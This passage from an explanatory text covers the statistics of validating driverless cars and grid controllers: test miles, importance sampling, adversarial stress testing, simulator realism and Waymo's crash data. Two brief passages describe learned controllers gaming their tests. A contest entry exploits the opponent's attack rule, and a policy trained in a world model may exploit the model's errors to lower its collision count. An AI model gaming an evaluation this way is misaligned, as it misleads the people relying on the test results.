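Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers is much harder than showing that it is no worse, if no deaths occur. Let h be the human death rate per mile and r the fleet's rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed as

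n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. With h at 1.09 and r at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 11.3 billion miles.

Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so a gap of 25 is large enough to stand out. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts would be 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. Because the gap is squared in the formula, detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

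Larger fleets can finish the testing sooner. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 11.3 billion miles in just over five years, but a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has already released its product. The human death rate used for comparison also changes during testing. According to NHTSA, the US traffic death rate fell from 1.19 to 1.10 per 100 million miles between 2024 and 2025, a drop of nearly 8%.

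Evidence accumulates even more slowly for power grids, since each operator has only one grid. To show that a controller causes a major blackout no more than once in ten years, the operator would need 30 years without one. A city can run the same signal controller at 1,000 junctions and collect 1,000 junction-years of data in a year, but one snowstorm or software fault could affect all of them at once, so these aren't 1,000 independent trials.

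### When the software or the city changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same throughout the test. If Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would, by itself, show only that that version's death rate was below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

Miles driven with an earlier version still count as evidence when most of the software is unchanged, but they should not all count in full, because a small change can introduce a new fault. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining alone can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The developer needs a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe in the situations the old one handled.

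A new city raises the same problem because it has a different mix of situations. Suppose a fleet has driven 272 million miles without a death, but only 272,000 of them (0.1%) in snow. Its death rate in snow could then be as high as 1.1 per 100,000 miles. If 10% of driving in the next city is in snow, deaths in snow alone could reach 110 per 100 million miles driven in that city, 100 times the human rate. The fleet may well be much safer than that, but it has driven too few miles in snow to show it.

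The human crash rate used for comparison also varies by city. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.47 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix. A fleet with three such crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

### Counting milder events and earlier evidence

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can estimate their rates much sooner. Kalra and Paddock give these figures for the miles a fleet would need:

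| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo (2023) found that 7.1 million miles in total were enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, though it hadn't yet driven enough in Los Angeles for a separate comparison there.

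Using injuries as evidence about deaths assumes that driverless cars have about as many injuries per death as human drivers, roughly 71. This might not hold. Suppose a driverless car halves the injury rate by avoiding low-speed collisions but sometimes fails to detect people on fast, dark roads. If one death occurs for every 30 injuries, the car would have 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, 18% more than human drivers.

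Another reply to Kalra and Paddock comes from *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. One contributor argues that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in it before road testing, and the useful question is how much road driving adds to that confidence.

For example, suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls to 1% by Bayes' rule. The rule of three alone would still allow a death rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles.

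The result depends heavily on how likely the engineers thought the flaw was before the drive. If they had given it a 50% chance, it would still have an 8% chance after the same drive. If the flaw raised the death rate only to 2, still well above the human rate, its chance would fall only from 10% to 4%. The calculation doesn't include flaws that nobody thought of. The mailing list contributor accepts much of this, writing that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

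### Making rare situations common in a simulator

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than real traffic does. To get a realistic crash rate from such a test, the developer has to correct for the extra danger. Importance sampling does this with the same kind of weight that adjusts an old test score for a new city:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × [ w(x₁) × c₁ + … + w(xₙ) × cₙ ]

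w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here c is 1 if simulated trip x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often such a trip occurs in real traffic, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test.

In this invented example, another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000. The car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. The tester simulates 10,000 trips and makes a dangerous cut-in happen on half of them.

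| | No dangerous cut-in | Dangerous cut-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real trips | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Share of simulated trips | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Crashes | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, which gives the correct rate of one crash in five million trips. An ordinary simulation would have needed 500 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the traffic model that supplies p. If the model assumes that dangerous cut-ins occur on one trip in 100,000 but they really occur on three, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs.

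The estimate will also be too low if the simulator leaves out a type of failure. Suppose the car also crashes on one trip in two million because someone steps out from behind a parked van. The true rate is then seven crashes per ten million trips, but a simulator without pedestrians will still give two.

If the tester includes pedestrians but doesn't make these encounters more frequent, only about one in 400 tests of 10,000 trips would include such a crash. The other 399 would give an estimate that is far too low, and the margin of error wouldn't reflect the problem. In the one test that included the crash, it would have a weight of 2, and the estimate would be nearly 300 times too high. The method is statistically unbiased because the average over endless repetitions is correct, but a developer usually runs the test once.

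### Training traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic involves many vehicles that each make a choice several times a second, which is too many choices for anyone to set q by hand, as we could in the cut-in example. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose q. The simulated vehicles around the car mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight for a trip is the product of p/q over all the choices made during it.

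Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because few moments in a typical drive affect whether a crash occurs, and the rest add noise that hides them. Feng and colleagues deleted every step where they estimated that a crash was impossible within a short time, such as one second, then joined the remaining steps and trained on those. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the steps. They rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Rewarding crashes alone could have led it to repeat one easy type of crash and neglect the others.

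The table shows how many tests were necessary to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, 400 metres of two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulation, 25 kilometres of three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on an urban test track, with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

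For the 400-metre drive, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates from the two methods agreed. This supports the mathematics, but both simulations used the same traffic model. Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreement with that simulated traffic. Their tests varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not conditions such as weather.

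Some of the same researchers have since built a safety assessment that outside testers could apply to any driverless car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used it to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

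*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic simulation in which drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle. To make the traffic realistic, the researchers adjusted the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics. Simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. Since the researchers tuned the model to crash data, this match is weak evidence that the model is also right about the situations a driverless car would meet. For instance, people may react differently to a car that stops without warning.

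The Autoware result is also an easy case for the method. Autoware crashed once every 332 miles, so about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have been enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. The method matters most for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver or safer, and any error in the traffic model could easily change the conclusion about that car.

The assessment also tests 14 driving skills, of which Autoware passed six. One of the six was responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cases. If the cases were a random sample, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, by the rule of three. Liu and colleagues instead chose more cases from the dangerous end of the range, and assumed that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. They use this assumption to claim 95% confidence, but a learned policy doesn't necessarily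 behave the same way in similar situations.

### Using a simulator to save real tests

A simulator can also reduce the number of real tests without replacing them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n real drives and run each one again in a simulator. They then simulate k more scenes that have no real test of the current system. If F is a real result, G is the simulated result for the same scene and G′ is a result from the extra simulations, their estimate of the real average is

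average of F − β × (average of G − average of G′)

This is a control variate, which corrects for chance in which scenes the real drives sampled. If those scenes happened to be easy, the car will also do better than usual in their simulated versions, so G will be higher on average than G′ and the formula will lower the estimate. The constant β reflects how much F tends to change when G changes.

If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error appears in both G and G′ and cancels. More generally, a poor simulator makes the correction less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as both sets of scenes come from the mix the car will meet in use. This is a major advantage over importance sampling, in which every result comes from simulated traffic.

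The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results:

variance of the estimate = (variance of F / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by only a quarter. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, found that the correlation varied widely between settings. The last two columns of the table show how many expensive tests would give the same precision.

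| Expensive test | Cheap test | Correlation | With the cheap test | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | Simulation | 0.995 | 138 | 807 |
| Closed-loop simulation near long vehicles, distance error | Open-loop simulation | 0.79 | 350 | 715 |
| Real four-legged robot, speed error | Simulation | 0.07 | 200 | 200 |

For the robot, the researchers used 50 of the 200 real tests to train a network that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commands. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. The variances they report imply only about 6% more, because the 50 training tests couldn't also count towards the estimate.

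The correlation for the car is probably very high largely because the simulator reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, and the same policy drives in both the recording and the reconstruction. The distance to the nearest vehicle will therefore usually be similar. A scene where the car leaves its recorded path and other drivers have to react would be a harder test of the simulator.

Luo and colleagues also state that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe outcomes. If none of the 138 real drives ended in a crash, F would be 0 for every drive, and β would also be 0. The formula would then give a crash rate of zero with no margin of error, whatever happened in the simulator. By the rule of three, however, 138 drives without a crash would still be compatible with a crash rate as high as about one in 50 drives.

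## Searching for failures before release

To fix a flaw before release, a developer has to find it but doesn't need to know how often it would cause a failure. If a flaw makes a car crash on one trip in ten million, simulating 10,000 ordinary trips has only a 0.1% chance of producing that crash. A stress test, which deliberately creates hard, rare or faulty conditions, might produce it within minutes.

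A crash found by searching in simulation shows what to repair, but not how common it would be in a city, because the tester chose the conditions. The search can't recover that rate unless it weights each simulated trip to correct for this choice, as importance sampling does. A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

### Scenario catalogues

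The most direct approach is to list the situations a car should handle and test each one. An entry might be "a person steps out from behind a parked van". Engineers turn it into tests by choosing values for the car's speed, the person's speed, the distance between them, the light and the wetness of the road.

Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the tests include, and it depends on what one counts. Suppose each of the five quantities has five possible values.

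| What the tests must include | Tests needed for 100% coverage |
| --- | --- |
| The entry itself | 1 |
| Every value of every quantity | 5 |
| Every pair of values from two different quantities | 25 |
| Every combination of all five quantities | 3,125 |

A supplier could report complete coverage under any of these rules. Suppose the car hits the person only at one combination of light, wetness and walking speed. There are 125 combinations, and 25 tests can include at most 25 of them. A supplier who covered every pair with 25 tests would still have at least an 80% chance of missing the failure.

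*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that engineers generally can't assume an automated car that passes the hardest version of a test will also pass the easier ones, although they often assume this of hardware. A car might stop for a vehicle that is very close, for example, but misjudge one slightly further away and pull out in front of it. Testing only the hardest version of each situation would save effort, but it could miss such failures.

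Two international standards guide this work. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing automated driving with scenarios, and groups the causes of danger by whether they affect how the car perceives the road, judges the traffic or controls its own movement. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Developers who follow it try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

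A catalogue can't list unknown failures, because it contains only what somebody has recorded or imagined. An entry for one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed the backlog that stopped much of Waymo's fleet in December 2025.

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 200 of them are the only example of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The estimate holds only while the mix of events stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a new city.

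### Letting an adversary choose the conditions

A program can search for dangerous combinations that nobody listed, as long as the simulator can represent them. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a second policy, the adversary, learns to make the system under test fail. The adversary's environment is the simulator, including the system under test. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading.

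Causing any failure at all is too easy. An oncoming driver can always swerve at the last moment, and no car could avoid that crash. The adversary therefore looks for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in failure:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), where the run must end in a failure

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s, according to a model that the tester supplies. Lee and colleagues turn this goal into rewards:

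- At each ordinary step, the adversary receives log p(x | s), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary that collects the most reward has also found the most likely path. If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, the adversary learns to cause failures first and then to make them more likely. The adversary needs no access to the system's internals, so an outside tester could use this method on a supplier's software.

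### A car and a pedestrian

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The model of likely behaviour assumed that, on average, a pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction at the same pace.

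The researchers replaced the log probability with a simpler penalty of −log(1 + M) per step, where M is roughly how many standard deviations the disturbance is from its mean in the model. A collision added nothing to the total. A run without one lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Here are three invented runs, scored with natural logarithms.

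| Run | Disturbances | How it ends | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | No collision, 2 metres apart | −12,000 |
| B | 3 standard deviations for 20 steps, as the pedestrian turns towards the car | Collision | −28 |
| C | 1 standard deviation for 2 steps | Collision | −1.4 |

The adversary would choose C. A total this close to zero means that almost nothing unusual has to happen for the car to hit someone.

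The real search found a collision of this kind. In one set-up, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane and walked towards it at 1.4 metres per second. In the best run, which had a total of −1.7, the pedestrian crossed almost exactly as the model predicted. The car hit the pedestrian because its software ignored anyone not yet on the road.

If the lane is 3.6 metres wide, the pedestrian takes roughly 1.6 seconds to reach the road and another 1.3 seconds to reach the middle of the lane. A car that would arrive there at the same moment is about 32 metres away when the pedestrian sets off, but only about 14 metres away when the pedestrian steps onto the road. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it could stop in time only if it reacted before the pedestrian stepped onto the road.

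Koren and colleagues knew that their driving program was unsafe, so their experiment shows that the search can find a flaw but provides no evidence about how safe commercial cars are. In their other two set-ups, the search found collisions with totals of −62 and −52, in which a pedestrian turned towards the car. The researchers blamed the pedestrian and concluded that these collisions gave the developer nothing to fix. They suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of fault.

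In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) also report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

The preference for likely disturbances can also hinder the search. Run A has no disturbances, so only the large penalty at the end makes it unattractive. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. Rewarding it for getting closer to a failure helps, and so does the exploration method they tested, which found failures without any information about distance. Distance is easy to define for a car and a pedestrian, but it is less obvious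 how to measure how close a fleet of cars is to blocking an ambulance.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

In the method's most substantial published test, Lee and colleagues used prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X has since been accepted as the successor to an older system called TCAS. The researchers counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

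The adversary mainly controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found a failure from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the adversary found a failure, not the rate at which the system would fail in ordinary flight. In nearly six million simulated encounters between aircraft, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousandth as high. The adversary succeeded so often because it could combine events that rarely coincide, such as a sharp turn, a steep descent and a change of altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. For the other 82 starting positions, the researchers couldn't tell whether failure was impossible or the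 search had missed it.

Many of the failures involved flying that pilots would hardly ever attempt, but one pointed to a problem in the design. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so when there were three, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to follow the same vertical rate, and they came closer together without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this and was working on it. The search found the problem without any hint from the team, which is better evidence for the method than the number of failures it found.

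Lee and colleagues also used the search to compare two systems, ACAS X and TCAS. They ran both against the same source of disturbances and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, the search returned 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. With the roles reversed, it returned 39.

This kind of comparison would suit software updates, because a developer could search for situations that the old version handles but the new one doesn't.

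### An opponent that removes power lines

The obvious disturbance on a power grid is the loss of a line. In the 2020 grid contest, an opponent disconnected lines more or less at random. Pan, Lee and colleagues instead trained an opponent to choose the most damaging lines, by rewarding it whenever the controller lost reward (*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, 2021).

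This opponent could cut one line every 50 steps, or about four hours. It could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. They tested it on KAIST and PARL, two controllers that each won a contest in 2020. For comparison, they included an opponent from *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) that favours heavily loaded lines. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout in ten test scenarios, each lasting at most 864 steps, or three days.

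| Opponent | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random lines | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Mostly heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned choice of lines | 160 | 35 | 7 |

PARL completed every scenario when no opponent was present. Against the learned opponent, it lasted 35 minutes on average.

Scores without an opponent didn't reliably show which controller was more robust either. In a separate comparison, KAIST lasted 790 steps without an opponent, and NANYANG, which had come third in the contest KAIST won, lasted 451. Against an opponent trained on KAIST, KAIST lasted 18 steps and NANYANG 98. KAIST did worse even against an opponent trained on NANYANG, lasting 118 steps to NANYANG's 186. It did slightly better than NANYANG against a third opponent, trained on a weaker controller.

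Unlike adaptive stress testing, this search does not account for how likely each disturbance is. That is reasonable for a single outage, because the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive any single outage. Most runs against the learned opponent ended after one cut. However, some outages may be impossible for any controller to survive, as van der Sar and colleagues suspected of the attacks in their tests.

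Pan and colleagues then continued training KAIST while the learned opponent attacked it, and the results suggest that many of the blackouts were avoidable. On the larger grid, KAIST's survival time against this kind of opponent rose from 46 steps to 333. It also completed all ten scenarios when there was no opponent, which it hadn't done before. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, since KAIST improved much less when it trained for the same time against random cuts. That version lasted longer against random cuts than the original did, but only 24 steps against the learned opponent.

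A controller can also adapt to the rules of the test. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a 2026 grid contest that completed 189 of 208 scenarios. The contest's opponent cancels an attack on a region if any line it could target there is out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid is not too heavily loaded.

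The researchers say that this tactic depends on the contest's rule. On a real grid, lightning can strike a region where a line is already disconnected, and the missing line could make the next outage worse. A city that wanted to use such a controller would need to retest it without this rule, or against an opponent that the designers had not studied.

### Scenes from learned world models

All these searches can test only situations that the simulator can produce. A conventional simulator has only the objects, weather and behaviour that its programmers added. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes over time. It can then generate new scenes that respond to a car's actions.

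Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February 2026 that produces both camera images and lidar data. Its published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can choose the car's path, for instance to check whether it could have safely gone ahead in a recorded situation where it gave way.
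- They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and what other road users do.
- They can describe a scene or a change in the weather in words.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. This training helps the simulator generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, which a model trained only on the fleet's own driving might not be able to do. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce it. If few of the company's recordings include deep water, the model has to extrapolate how laser pulses reflect from a flooded street, and the lidar data could be wrong even if the images look convincing.

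Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on real roads. Nine months later, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco. Being able to simulate a flood was not enough to prevent this failure, though the simulated floods may still have been realistic, since Waymo may not have tested that situation.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a world model from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, trained on about 12.6 million video clips. Only about 78,000 of them, or 0.6%, belong to a category meant to supply crashes, emergencies and other unusual physical events. Of these, 37,000 came from conventional simulators, 29,000 from other video generators, and 12,000 from public datasets and other open sources. The last stage of training didn't use this category. Among the ordinary driving clips, 97.7% show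 few people or none.

The training data for a generator like this provides good evidence of how traffic moves on a quiet street, but much less of how a festival crowd reacts when a car edges forward. The generated crowds may still be realistic, but a developer can't infer that from the quality of the ordinary scenes. The developer could check by withholding real recordings of crowds from training and comparing the generated movements with them.

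The risk is greater if the driving policy and the generator learn from the same recordings. If those recordings include nobody on stilts, the policy may handle such people badly, and the generator may never produce one. The policy would then pass its tests because none of them would include a person on stilts.

A similar problem arises when developers train and test a policy in the same world model, as Xiaomi's team did using reinforcement learning. Their policy collided in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the better of two policies without this training. Some of the improvement may be real, but the policy may also have learned to exploit errors in the world model, which would lower its collision rate in the test without making it drive better.

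### Whether simulated failures happen on real roads

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator can mislead developers in two ways. It can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which raises false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more serious because it can let a dangerous car onto the road.

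Simulated traffic can cause both false alarms and missed failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators such as CARLA and SUMO typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded movements. A replayed vehicle won't slow down if the test car brakes early, so it may hit the test car when a real driver would have stopped. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules never glance at a phone, so the test car never has to cope with that kind of distraction.

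Developers can check for false alarms by repeating simulated failures on a test track, but this doesn't reveal false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but would fail on the track. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 scenarios and reports 50 failures, of which 30 also occur on the track. Suppose the car would also fail 20 of the 950 scenarios it passed in simulation if they were repeated on the track. Repeating only the 50 simulated failures would reveal the 20 false alarms but none of the 20 missed failures, which make up 40% of all the real failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure, the developer would have to repeat about 130 randomly chosen passes.

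Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, selected from 4,195 publications. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap, and 94% reported some measurement or validation. But only 61 of the 235 studies (26%) used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that its simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as it would on the road.

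*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) measured both images and behaviour, though only on one street. A neural network used camera images to steer a research car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich at a steady 20 kilometres per hour. The researchers then recreated the street in CARLA and let the same network drive there, using either CARLA's ordinary graphics or images from a three-dimensional reconstruction built from the real recording.

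| | Real street | Ordinary simulator | Reconstructed street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average share of the route completed | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Position outside the driving corridor | 0% of samples | Not measured | 67.3% of samples |
| Average steering jitter (radians per second) | 1.17 | Not measured | 0.87 |

In the ordinary simulator, the car left the road twice and crashed once. All three failures were false alarms, since the same network drove the real street successfully every time. The road layout was the same in both simulations, so the graphics probably caused the failures.

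The reconstruction corrected the overall result but not the details. By one common measure, the difference between simulated and real images fell by 85%, but the simulated car was outside its corridor in two thirds of the samples. It was outside by about half a metre on average, which matters on a street narrowed by parked vehicles. It also steered more smoothly than the real car, so a test for jerky steering would have given too favourable a result.

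The experiment could not have revealed false confidence, because the real car never failed. The simulated street had no moving traffic, and the researchers built it from a recording of the same street the car drove on. A developer who wants to predict how a car will behave on a new street has no such recording until someone has driven there.

Xiaomi's team ran six versions of a driving policy in its world-model simulator and in real vehicles, and reported correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. The team also reported that the versions ranked in the same order in both settings. These results seem to conflict, because a negative correlation means that high values on one measure go with low values on the other.

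The minus sign probably appears because a higher number is better on one measure and worse on the other. For example, if the simulator gives a safety score and the road test counts dangerous lane changes, a better version will have a higher score and a lower count. In that case, the strength of the relationship is 0.88 and 0.84, and the minus sign is no cause for concern. The report doesn't explain the sign, so this is an inference.

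With only six versions, the correlations are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and from 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. The agreement is probably not just luck, but it could be much weaker than it appears. Xiaomi's team also presents these two measures as examples and doesn't give results for collisions.

The versions may also have been easy to rank. If each was clearly better than the one before, almost any sensible test would rank them correctly, as would sorting them by release date. Ranking versions of nearly equal quality, or cars from different companies, would be harder.

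Even a perfect correlation would not make the simulator's failure rates correct. If the simulator showed exactly one fifth as many dangerous lane changes as the road tests for every version, the correlation would be 1. Xiaomi could still use the simulator to choose the best version, but anyone who used its figures to decide whether that version was safe enough would underestimate the number of dangerous lane changes by a factor of five.

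## Staged release and the record of live operation

A simulator can rank versions of a system correctly and still understate how often they fail, so developers also need evidence from real streets before they hand over control. They usually gather it in stages, giving the system more control or more places to operate at each stage. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

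| Stage | What is new | What a developer can learn | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Live inputs | Whether the system copes with today's sensor data, roadworks and weather | What its own actions would have led to |
| Supervised operation | The system acts, and a person can take over | How other road users react, and whether small errors compound | What would have happened if the person hadn't taken over |
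| Limited driverless service | Nobody on board can take over | Whether the fallback and remote help work | Rare harm, other cities, effects of a large fleet |
| Expansion | More cars, places and hours | Local differences, and failures that affect many cars at once | The rarest harm, and the effects of later software |
| Monitoring, with power to withdraw | Years of operation | Rare failures, and faults that an update introduces | Harm that nobody records |

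### What shadow mode misses

In shadow mode, the system receives live inputs and chooses actions, but a person or an older program stays in control. The inputs are real, so the developer doesn't depend on a simulator's graphics or old recordings, but the test is still open-loop because the system's choices don't affect what happens next.

Suppose a car's software would steer 5 centimetres too far towards the kerb every second. The human driver keeps the car centred, so the software starts each second from a good position and the log never shows an error of more than 5 centimetres. If the software were steering, the car would be 3 metres off course after a minute. The log also can't show how other people would have reacted, such as whether the driver behind would have stopped in time if the software had braked hard for a plastic bag. Similarly, a signal controller in shadow mode isn't tested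 on clearing the queues that its own choices would have caused.

Supervised driving fills this gap until the supervisor takes over. After that, the developer has to simulate what the car would have done, and the simulation may be wrong. Supervisors also make mistakes, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a supervisor behind the wheel. Only driverless service shows what happens when a car blocks a street with nobody inside to move it, and the effects of hundreds of stopped cars, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, appear only after the service expands.

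Driving more miles also exposes rarer faults. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so a fault that occurs once every million miles would occur about four times a week.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis have the fullest live record of the systems considered here. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published rates and reductions. They include every crash of each type, whoever was at fault.

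| Crashes in which | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone suffered a serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Someone reported any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts. They would be wider if they also included uncertainty about the human benchmark.

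The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and it had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Independent data suggest that other drivers caused most of these by running into a Waymo from behind.

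Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers build the human figures in four steps:

1. They count passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They divide by the miles that people drove in passenger vehicles on the same types of road.
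3. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police, which is 32% of the true total.
4. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.

The fourth step is the same kind of reweighting that adapts a test score to a new city:

human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area) × (human crash rate in that area)

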